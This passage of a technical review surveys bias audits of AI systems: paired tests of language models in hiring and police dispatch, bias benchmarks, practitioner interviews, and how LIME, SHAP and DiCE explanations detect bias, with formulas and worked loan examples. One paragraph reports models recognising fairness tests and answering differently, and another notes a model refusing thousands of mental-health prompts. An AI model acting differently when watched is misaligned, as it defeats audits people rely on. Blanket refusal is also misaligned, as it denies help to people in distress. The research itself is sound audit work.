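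Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With the details for Meta, three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap in a smaller model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11. When the commercial models had to write a short justification before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions not to discriminate, and 15 with some individual instructions.

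All of these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. They also found gaps in the same direction when they used details about General Motors and Palantir.

The bias may have appeared with realistic prompts partly because they made the models stricter. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with simple prompts and 40% with realistic ones. If a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are near the borderline, so a name can rarely change the decision. Strictness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3 27B also became biased while still accepting 83% of candidates.

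Karvonen and Marks also tested whether removing names would solve the problem. They took anonymous CVs and added one line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. They chose colleges of similar academic standing in the same two cities. The models favoured the candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse by up to about 8 points.

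A college may signal prestige or academic focus as well as race, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. Morehouse also signals the candidate's sex, because it is a men's college. Using different data, Karvonen and Marks had found a signal for race in the models' internal activity, and the gap shrank when they weakened that signal. This is their best evidence that race was involved. Whatever the cause, an employer could not have removed the gap by removing names from CVs.

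These experiments were still simpler than real hiring, because the prompts had no detailed job descriptions and the CVs came from a single occupation. The models are also well over a year old, and newer ones have done better in at least some tests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. It changed only the names, and none of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap in interview decisions between Black and white names was 0.2 points, and the data ruled out a gap larger than about half a point. However, the prompts were minimal, so these models might behave differently with the details that Karvonen and Marks added.

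Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models could detect when they were being tested. When four identical applications were presented together under different names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked later what the request had been for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They gave equal ranks just as consistently when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show how the models treat race. To get useful rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to disguise the test by mixing applications of different quality. In these tests, being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as belonging to any demographic group.

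### Emergency calls

If bias appears only in borderline cases, a test of obvious cases will miss it. The clearest evidence comes from Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They gave 11 models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked for a priority from 1 (no police response needed) to 5 (immediate specialist response needed). Each of the 15 scenarios had two versions, both given in English and Mandarin. The versions differed in whether the caller mentioned a sign that someone was Muslim, whether the caller described a suspect as Black, or whether someone was a man or a woman.

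In the six scenarios that described violence in progress, such as a stabbing, the added detail changed the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. In the other nine, which included an abandoned bag and a man loitering near a monument, the average was 0.207 levels. Every change of half a level or more came from these nine. The instructions required the models to send officers immediately to violent events in progress, which left little room for judgement on those calls.

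The direction of the bias depended on the scenario. When a man left a bag at a subway station, nine of the 11 models gave the English call a higher priority if he appeared to be Muslim. When a man loitered near a monument, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by 1.7 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin if he appeared to be Muslim. When a caller reported that a man had followed them home, the priority was higher if the caller was a woman, but lower on average if the suspect was Black. Averaging all the changes could make the bias look small because the increases and decreases would partly cancel out.

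Testing in only one language would also have been misleading. The average size of the bias across all scenarios was almost the same in English and Mandarin, but the differences between men and women were about twice as large in Mandarin, and the effect of describing a suspect as Black was about twice as large in English.

These numbers come from only five scenarios for each attribute. In the comparison for race, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other didn't mention race, so the first also gave the police more information about whom to look for. A third version with a suspect described as white would have separated the two effects.

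### Whether low bias carries over to other uses

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 12 sets of questions from nine areas to check whether a model with little bias in one use also has little in another. Some of the tests were paired, while others compared results between groups. Mekky and colleagues converted each result to a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less bias. The table shows some of these scores.

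| Model | Medicine | Law | Hiring | Education | Film recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3B | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.16 |

A model's score in one area is a poor guide to its score in another. Llama 3B had one of the best scores in law and one of the worst in hiring, while the three commercial models in the table did well in hiring and badly in law. A model can also get a good score by doing equally badly for every group. This may be why the Llama models' results in law were similar across groups, since they were much less accurate on the legal questions than the commercial models.

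The choice of test matters even within one area. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on one set of questions about mental health and 0.65 on another. Llama 3B did badly on the second set partly because it refused to answer more than 6,200 prompts, often when they mentioned a teenager or a minor. Mekky and colleagues counted these refusals against it. That seems reasonable for a system meant to help people in distress, but refusing to answer is a different problem from giving one group worse answers.

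In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of gender bias about occupations on the same ten models. Eight of the tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. The direction of the bias also differed between tests, as models tended to favour women when choosing between equal job candidates but followed the usual stereotypes when writing freely. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, so the study could have missed weak agreement between them. In the two tests that found almost no bias, most models nearly always gave a neutral answer such as "unknown", so a developer who used only one of those two would have learned very little.

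### What practitioners need from published tests

Many published tests go unused by the people they are meant to help. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate systems based on language models. The interviews were about representational harms, such as output that demeans or stereotypes a group. The participants knew of many published tests, but no more than one or two of them used any given test.

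First, the participants required a test to measure what it was meant to measure. One had examined a dataset for gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many examples merely contained words about gender. Second, the test had to fit their own system. A test based on casual conversation, for example, was of little use to someone who worked on a workplace tool. Half of the participants were also uncomfortable with public tests because the questions might have been in a model's training data.

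Participants also wanted results they could understand and act on. One asked about a bias score, "when will this number become problematic?" Some gave low priority to measuring harms they couldn't fix. Others had trouble with data licences or security rules, or had no time to look for existing tests. One participant's company preferred a short list of about 30 cases that the system must always pass, and it was unclear how to reduce a large dataset to such a list.

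Harvey and colleagues recommend that people who publish tests define exactly what they measure, explain what different scores mean, and make the tests easy to adapt. Their interview sample was small and probably overrepresented people with complaints. They emailed 73 practitioners they didn't know, and only one took part. The interviews therefore show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are.

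### Attributes that nobody varied

A statistically significant result in a well-designed paired test is strong evidence that the changed words altered the model's decisions, because everything else was the same. The result applies only to that change and to the prompts and cases tested, while real applicants differ in many ways at once. Suppose a hiring model marks down anyone with a long career break. It would pass a paired test on names because it would treat a man and a woman with identical CVs equally, but it would still reject women more often if women take more career breaks. Comparing selection rates among real applicants could reveal this.

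A paired test also measures only the effect of the attributes that the tester changes. Most of the hiring experiments compared Black names with white names and men with women. Karvonen and Marks did not test age, disability or pregnancy, for example. Young and Matthews describe an emergency medicine experiment in which a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in a patient's priority but race, language and insurance did not, so a tester who varied only race would have found no problem.

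Testing every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical. Ten attributes with two values each need ten comparisons if the tester changes one at a time, but they have 1,024 possible combinations. Language models can help by suggesting what to vary. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), one model lists attributes, and others write neutral CVs and versions that each change one listed attribute. However, the list covers only protected characteristics, so it would probably leave out homelessness.

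## How explanation methods are used to look for bias

An explanation method shows which inputs a decision depended on, so it can reveal a proxy that nobody had thought of, whereas a paired test requires the tester to choose an attribute in advance. LIME, SHAP and DiCE, three of the most widely used methods, each explain one decision at a time. To look for bias, a developer uses them to explain many decisions, averages the results for each group, and compares the averages.

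### LIME: a simple formula for one case

A complex model may be impossible to summarise as a whole, but a simple formula can often describe how it behaves near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on this idea. To explain why a model gave a loan applicant a low score, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original:

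weight = exp(−distance² ÷ width²)

If the developer sets the width to 1, a copy at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and a copy at a distance of 2 has a weight of 0.02, so only nearby copies count for much. LIME then looks for a linear formula, g, that comes as close as possible to the model's scores, f. It does this by minimising the following sum over all the copies:

Σ weight × (f − g)²

It also limits g to a few inputs so that people can read it. The coefficients of g are the explanation. A large negative coefficient for the applicant's postcode means that, for applications similar to this one, the postcode lowers the score.

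For text, LIME deletes words instead of changing values. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a model that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The model classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. It was a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Testing on held-out messages didn't reveal the problem because they contained the same signal.

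LIME can expose a model's reliance on a protected attribute. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) applied it to a model trained on German credit data biased against young people, and age appeared as an important input in the explanation.

The method has two main weaknesses. No linear formula will fit well if the model's behaviour changes sharply between similar cases, although the developer can measure the fit. The copies are also random, so a second run can give a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users against overlooking this kind of uncertainty. A developer should at least repeat the explanation a few times before treating a small coefficient as meaningful.

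### SHAP: dividing a score among the inputs

SHAP divides a model's score into parts that add up to it exactly, whereas LIME's coefficients need not. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the method on Shapley values from game theory, which divide a team's winnings among its players.

The calculation starts from the model's average score, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how much each one moves the expected score. The order can matter. Suppose a model adds 0.4 to the score of anyone who has both a steady job and savings, and the starting point is an applicant with neither. Whichever input comes second then appears to add the whole 0.4. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each input receives 0.2. The general formula is:

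φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for input i, M is the number of inputs, S is a set of other inputs, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, and the sum covers every possible S. A model with 10 inputs has 1,024 sets to evaluate, and one with 30 has more than a billion, so the software usually estimates the attributions from a sample.

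For a linear model the formula becomes much simpler, provided the software treats the inputs as independent of each other:

φᵢ = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

### A loan model with a postcode flag

Suppose a lender uses a linear model with three inputs, none of which is race. One input is a flag that equals 1 for applicants from certain postcodes and 0 for everyone else, and its weight is −0.3. The flag equals 1 for 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B, which are racial groups of equal size.

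Half of all applicants have the flag, so its average value is 0.5. An applicant with the flag has an attribution of −0.3 × (1 − 0.5), or −0.15, and an applicant without it has an attribution of +0.15. The average attribution is −0.09 in Group A and +0.09 in Group B, so the flag contributes −0.18 to the gap in mean score. The same calculation works for the other inputs.

| Input | Weight | Mean in Group A | Mean in Group B | Part of the gap (A − B) |
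|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode flag | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.18 |
| Income, in units of $10,000 | 0.05 | 4 | 5 | −0.05 |
| Late payments last year | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.03 |
| Race | not an input | | | 0 |
| Total | | | | −0.20 |

The parts add up to the whole gap, and they would do so for any model, however complex. Each applicant's score equals the average score plus that applicant's attributions. If the developer averages this equation within each group and subtracts one average from the other, the average score cancels out:

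mean score in A − mean score in B = Σ (mean φᵢ in A − mean φᵢ in B)

The only condition is that the developer uses the same starting point for both groups.

### Why the split does not settle whether the gap is unfair

The table shows how the model produces the gap, but not whether the lender should be using the flag. Borrowers in the flagged postcodes may default more often because a large local employer has closed, or because the lender used to charge them higher interest and the higher payments caused the defaults. The flag accounts for −0.18 in either case, but using it would be much harder to defend in the second. To find out which explanation is right, the developer has to find out where the training data came from.

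The zero for race is also easy to misread. It is correct in that the model never uses race, but most of the gap between the racial groups comes from a proxy for it. A developer who checked only the attribution for race would find nothing wrong. A developer can find the problem by checking whether the inputs that account for the gap carry information about race, for instance by trying to predict race from them, as Gillis did with mortgage applications.

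Even race's attribution of zero depends on how the software calculates v(S). Suppose the developer adds race to the inputs to be explained, and an applicant from Group A has the flag. If the software treats the inputs as independent, race still receives zero. If it uses the patterns in the data, knowing the applicant's race makes the flag more likely, which lowers the expected score. Leaving the other inputs aside, the flag lowers the expected score by 0.15 when nothing is known, by 0.24 when race is known, and by 0.3 when the flag itself is known. Race therefore changes the expected score by −0.09 if it is added before the flag and by 0 if it is added after, so its attribution is the average, −0.045. The flag receives the remaining −0.105.

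Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way and suggested assuming independent features as an approximation. They also proved that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with certain desirable properties, such as adding up to the score. The proof leaves the choice of v open, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. A report that race "received no attribution" therefore means little unless it also states which v the developer used.

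The gap between two groups' mean scores can also differ from the gap in decisions. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8. The means are equal, but a model with a threshold of 0.6 approves nobody in the first group and half of the second. Conversely, two inputs can have opposite effects that cancel out and leave the decisions equal. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) concludes that equal mean attributions are neither necessary nor sufficient for two groups to be treated the same in this sense.

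To explain a gap in selection rates, a developer can apply SHAP to the yes-or-no decisions instead of the scores, and the attributions will then split that gap among the inputs. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) develops a related method that redefines v so that the attributions add up to a measure of bias, and *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) both tests for a gap and attributes it to particular inputs. These methods still need a comparison between groups to show how large the gap is. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) recommends using explanations alongside tests for disparate impact.

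### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. Suppose a loan applicant from a flagged postcode is 0.2 below the score needed for approval. With the weights in the table, the model would approve the loan if the applicant earned $40,000 more, had two fewer late payments, or lived in another postcode.

Which change is smallest depends on how the software compares a dollar of income with a late payment or a house move. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, designed DiCE to offer several different changes that a person could realistically make. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) sets out the quantity that DiCE minimises, which is roughly:

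average prediction error + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

The prediction error is small when a suggested change produces the desired decision. The distance is small when the change is small, and the diversity is large when the suggestions differ from each other. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂ to set how much distance and diversity matter.

Developers can use counterfactuals to test for bias in two ways. The first is to count how often each group's counterfactuals change a particular input. If the software has to change women's recorded sex to get them approved but rarely has to change men's, the model probably treats being a woman as a disadvantage. This test works only if the software may change inputs that applicants can't change themselves, even though such changes would be useless as advice to them. The second is to measure each group's burden, the average distance between rejected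 people and their counterfactuals. In the loan example, an applicant without the flag who is 0.1 below the threshold needs another $20,000 of income. An otherwise identical applicant with the flag is 0.4 below it and needs another $80,000.

However, burden can be misleading because it leaves out everyone the model approved. If the flag pushes many Group A applicants from just above the threshold to just below it, they need only small changes to be approved, so Group A's average burden may fall even though more of its members are rejected. The developer should therefore look at burden and rejection rates together.

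### The three methods on the same models

In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) compared how LIME, SHAP and DiCE explain models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used US census data from 1994 and more recent data from California and Louisiana. Their main model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. They treated a prediction of high income as the favourable outcome and explained 100 decisions for each group and type of outcome, or 50 for the Louisiana data.

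The second column of the table below shows how much more often the model made a favourable prediction for men than for women, or for white people than for Black people. The LIME and SHAP columns give the difference between the two groups' average attributions for sex or race. The DiCE column shows how much more often the counterfactuals of women or Black people changed their sex or race.

| Attribute and data | Gap in favourable predictions | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
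|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, US 1994 | 16.5 points | 0.132 | 0.014 | 43 points |
| Sex, California | 10.8 points | 0.116 | 0.076 | 10 points |
| Sex, Louisiana | 25.6 points | 0.216 | 0.194 | 16 points |
| Race, US 1994 | 9.9 points | 0.002 | −0.092 | 66 points |
| Race, California | 13.7 points | 0.030 | 0 | 52 points |
| Race, Louisiana | 26.1 points | 0.095 | 0.085 | 62 points |

For sex, all three methods showed an effect in the same direction but of different sizes. The results for race differed much more. On the 1994 data, LIME showed almost no difference, SHAP showed one with the opposite sign, and DiCE showed a very large one, so a developer's conclusion could have depended on which tool they chose.

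The methods give different results partly because they measure different things. Papanikou and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to explain favourable predictions and DiCE to explain unfavourable ones, so the results describe different people. DiCE also counts how often an attribute changes, not how strongly it affects the score. But LIME and SHAP gave different results for race even though both explained favourable predictions.

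Retraining the model without race left the gap on the 1994 data almost unchanged, at 10.2 points. This fits LIME's result, because it suggests race had little effect of its own. But the new model may have relied more on proxies for race, so the unchanged gap doesn't prove that LIME was right about the original model.

Removing sex had a clearer effect. The gap between men and women fell from 25.6 points to 12.9 in Louisiana, but only from 16.5 to 15.2 on the 1994 data, where the SHAP attributions for marital status and family relationship increased. The relationship field has categories such as husband and wife, so it can reveal a person's sex directly. A comparison of selection rates would have shown that the gap remained, but the attributions indicated which inputs to investigate. This is probably their best use in bias testing.

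Averaging the sizes of attributions without their signs can also hide differences between groups. When Papanikou and colleagues ignored the signs of LIME's attributions on the 1994 data, sex appeared about equally important for men and women. With the signs included, it helped men and hurt women. In the loan example, the flag's attribution has a size of 0.15 for every applicant, so averaging only the sizes would show no difference between the groups.

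Papanikou and colleagues found that, among everyone with an unfavourable prediction, DiCE's burden was higher for women than for men and higher for Black people than for white people. On the 1994 data, for instance, the average distance was 5.1 for women and 3.9 for men. But among high earners in Louisiana whom the model wrongly predicted to have low incomes, women had a lower burden than men (3.2 against 3.6), even though the model made this mistake more often for women. This could be because the women's rejections were closer to the threshold, but it could also be chance, because the sample was small.

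Papanikou and colleagues also replaced inputs with their average values, starting with the ones each method ranked most important. The model's predictions changed faster than when they replaced inputs in a random order, so all three methods can identify inputs that matter. It is less clear how well the methods detect bias, because all the original models in the study favoured one group. The results therefore do not show how often the methods would wrongly identify an unbiased model as biased.

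### Explaining decisions about hate speech

Researchers can also check explanation methods against a paired test. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (*Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, 2025) did this with five language models that labelled online comments as toxic or not. They chose comments that mentioned a race, gender or religion, replaced the words for one group with words for another, and measured how much each model's predicted probability changed. They then applied 16 versions of explanation methods to the original comments and recorded the largest attribution for an identity word, such as "Black" or "Muslim".

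If explanations reveal bias, the comments with large attributions should be the ones whose results change most after the swap. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. The table shows some of the correlations for race in two of the models, BERT (a small model from 2018) and Qwen3-4B (a more recent one).

| Method | How it measures a word's importance | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
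|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | hides the word and measures the change in output | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Gradient, by size | measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the word's numerical form | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Attention | uses the weights with which the model combines words | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Kernel SHAP | estimates Shapley values from a sample of word sets | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Some explanation methods were clearly useful for finding bias. Wang and colleagues flagged the half of the comments with the largest gradient scores in Qwen3-4B. Swapping the race changed the model's probability by an average of 5 percentage points in the flagged comments and 0.09 points in the rest. Asking the model whether bias had influenced its answers worked far worse. It answered yes for 86 of 4,000 comments, and the swap affected those comments less than the others.

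Kernel SHAP did badly in the study, although SHAP is among the most popular methods. This result may not apply to a loan model with a few inputs, where the software can calculate Shapley values exactly. Still, popularity is a poor reason to choose a method. Faithfulness, which the study measured by how well an explanation predicts the effect of hiding words, is also a poor reason, because the more faithful methods were not consistently better at finding biased predictions.

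An explanation can flag a single comment without the developer having to swap the identity words and compare the two versions, which helps once the system is running. The developer still needs a list of identity words to look for, though Wang and colleagues got nearly the same results with only a few pronouns as with 222 words for each gender. A word list would be little help in finding bias against a dialect, since the relevant signal may be spread across the whole sentence.

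Explanations were less useful for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues ranked versions of each model by their average reliance on identity words in one set of comments, then checked the ranking against paired tests on another set. No explanation method consistently matched the simpler approach of running paired tests on both sets. For the larger language models, that approach put the versions in exactly the right order. One likely reason is that methods for reducing bias also change how a model's attributions behave, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Neither approach could predict which version would have the smallest gaps in error rates between groups, which again suggests developers should measure those gaps directly.

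The third experiment used explanations during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on identity words:

total loss = error on the task + α × reliance on identity words

A larger α makes the penalty stronger. One version, tested on BERT, cut the gap in miss rates between comments about Black people and comments about white people from 8.9 percentage points to 2.1, while accuracy fell by one point. But its gap in overall accuracy grew, so a developer who checked only miss rates would have overestimated the improvement.

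Training a model against an explanation method can also make that method less useful as a test for bias. After Wang and colleagues penalised attention to identity words, attention became much worse at revealing the bias that remained, while occlusion and most gradient methods that measured size still worked. A developer who trains a model this way should test it with a different method. Most of these comparisons were automatic, but in a small study of 48 comments, Wang and colleagues found that some explanations, including occlusion, helped people spot biased predictions, while others helped little.

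### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how explanations can be made to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. Explanations can also be wrong by accident, and more often for some groups than for others.

The fidelity of an explanation is how closely it reproduces the model's outputs. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured fidelity for different groups in data on income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. LIME's largest failure was in explaining a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. For the racial group with the worst explanations, LIME's formulas agreed with the network 21 percentage points less often than they did on average. The difference between men and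 women in the income data was similar in size. The gaps were at most 2.4 points when the model was a logistic regression, which is much closer to a linear formula.

SHAP had no gap when it used all the inputs, because its attributions always add up to the model's score. But attributions can have the right total and still give too much credit to one input and too little to another, so the lack of a gap doesn't show that the attributions were correct. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to fewer inputs, as developers often do to make explanations readable, it had gaps too.

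Differences in fidelity matter for bias testing because a developer may use the explanation as a substitute for the model. Suppose a model approves 50% of Group A and 40% of Group B, while the simple formula that imitates it approves 50% and 48%. The formula is right on average about Group A and 8 points too high for Group B, so the gap appears to be 2 points instead of 10. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that this holds in general:

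gap in the explanation − gap in the model = average error in A − average error in B

Each output of the explanation equals the model's output plus an error, so the gap between two groups' average explanation outputs equals the gap in the model's average outputs plus the difference between the groups' average errors. Errors in opposite directions cancel out within a group, so only errors in a consistent direction distort the gap. In the experiments, the average errors of two groups differed by no more than about 5 points, even where the rates of agreement between explanation and model differed by 21. Unfaithful explanations would therefore have distorted the measured gap much less than the difference in agreement suggests, though they would still have given many individuals a wrong account of the decisions made about them.

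More recent tests have found the problem in other settings. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) compared six explanation methods across many combinations of model, dataset and measure of quality. It found significant and sizeable differences between genders in 59% of the combinations for SHAP and 57% for LIME. All six methods had such differences in at least about half of their combinations.

The 2026 survey describes research on healthcare predictions in which LIME and SHAP explanations were less faithful and less stable for minority patients, perhaps because the training data included too few of them. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) examined other possible causes, missing inputs and differences between the training data and the people the model is tested on. In its simulations, leaving out a relevant input could make explanations worse, especially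 for the disadvantaged group.

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to correct LIME by giving extra weight to the cases it had got wrong. This narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets but did not eliminate them. They also retrained two of the models to treat groups more equally, but the explanations still fitted some groups better than others. A developer who relies on LIME or a similar approximation should therefore report its fidelity for each group, not only the average. Developers can also avoid the need for an approximation by using a model simple enough for people to read directly, as Amsterdam did.

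## Whether people find bias when shown explanations

An accurate explanation helps only if the person reading it notices the problem. To test whether people do, researchers plant a known fault in a model, show people explanations of its outputs, and ask them to judge the model. The fault is usually simpler than discrimination, such as reliance on a hospital's label in an X-ray. But such a model resembles one that uses postcode as a proxy for race, because both can do well on held-out data for a reason the developer would reject.

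### Planting a fault to know the right explanation

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to estimate the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis, and recognise dog breeds. Before training, they added a spurious signal to the pictures in one category. For example, they put a tag with a hospital's initials on every hand X-ray in the "pre-puberty" category. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background.

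They then checked whether each model depended on the signal by adding it to pictures the model had placed in other categories. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% of these pictures moved to the category linked with the signal. They called it "normal" if fewer than 10% moved, whichever of the three signals they added. When a spurious model classified a tagged picture, the correct explanation was therefore the tag alone.

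They tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions marked the parts of a picture that mattered most to the output. TCAV, a concept-based method, measured how much the model's score for a category depended on a concept the developer had chosen, such as the wrist or a hospital tag. The developer collects pictures that show the concept, and the software finds the direction in the model's internal activity that separates them from other pictures. It then calculates how the category's score responds to a small move in that direction. The third method ranked the training pictures by their influence on a result.

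Adebayo and colleagues judged the explanations on three measures:

- Known-signal detection compares a spurious model's explanation of a picture containing the signal with the correct explanation. A close match is good.
- Cause for concern compares the explanations of a spurious model and a normal one for pictures without the signal. A close match is bad, because a developer who doesn't know about the signal would see nothing unusual.
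- False alarm compares the explanations of the two models for pictures with the signal. A close match is bad, because the normal model appears to use a signal that it ignores.

For feature attributions, they measured how similar two explanations looked. Identical images score 1 and unrelated photographs score below 0.005. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the hand X-rays. Guided Backprop has its own columns because its results differed from those of the other three attribution methods.

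| Measure | Good result | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | high | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | low | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | low | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The attributions marked the tag fairly well but not the blur. They also tended to mark the tag even when the model wasn't using it, so a developer who saw a highlighted tag could not be sure the model relied on it. Guided Backprop was best at detecting the known tag but had the worst false-alarm score.

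The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. For three of the methods the similarity was weak, so the spurious models' explanations differed from the normal models'. But a developer usually has no normal model to compare against, and an explanation of an untagged picture cannot highlight a tag.

When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both with fewer false alarms, but it had difficulty detecting the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. The ranking of training pictures could even give false reassurance, because spurious models did better than normal ones on a common check of whether the most influential training pictures belong to the same category as the picture being explained.

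### Reviewers with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to review models that recognised dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or the predictions with one kind of explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

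| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attributions (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV led participants to reject the spurious models, but only when they had been warned and the signal was visible. No other method did so, with or without a warning. Warned participants who saw only predictions still gave the spurious models a 4, so the warning alone was not enough.

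The explanations may have had some effect on people who weren't given a warning. The median rating for spurious models was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with each kind of explanation. With attributions and TCAV, this was also one point below the median for normal models. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an unsure reviewer may not stop a release. The influential training pictures didn't help people distinguish the models, because every median was 3.

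The study is over four years old and covers only image models. It also shows little about how people would react to a model that relies on a protected attribute, which they may recognise as a problem more readily than reliance on a stripe.

### Why people overlook what an explanation shows

Some people notice a strange pattern and invent a reason for it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted income from 1994 US census data. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalised additive model, or GAM, which adds up a separate curve for each input so that people can read it directly. The researchers had changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants expressed doubt about the jump. One of the others said, "Not sure why,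 but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise, but they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were about as willing to deploy it as the others. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deployment. No more than 6% could accurately describe what the scores in any of the charts meant.

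One participant concluded from the real SHAP charts that ethnicity and gender had little influence on the model. But the strongest predictor was marital status, which Papanikou and colleagues' results suggest is a likely proxy for sex in this census data. Another participant who saw the same charts found this suspicious and asked whether a lender should really favour married people over single people.

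People may also rely on what they already believe about an input instead of reading the explanation. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports this from a trial run with a model of house prices. Participants who saw a label such as "crime rate" tended to assume its effect, so the researchers replaced the labels with codes. In the main study, 46 people with technical backgrounds used either LIME or SHAP. SHAP explanations were significantly harder to understand for cases near the boundary between two categories. This is a serious weakness for bias testing, which depends heavily on such cases.

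Correct predictions can also discourage people from looking further. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022), 18 machine-learning practitioners each spent an hour examining a model that recognised ten bird species. Some of its planted faults caused obvious errors, such as recognising one woodpecker by the cactus in the training pictures and failing when there was no cactus. Other faults still produced correct answers, such as recognising a species of duck by the water around it.

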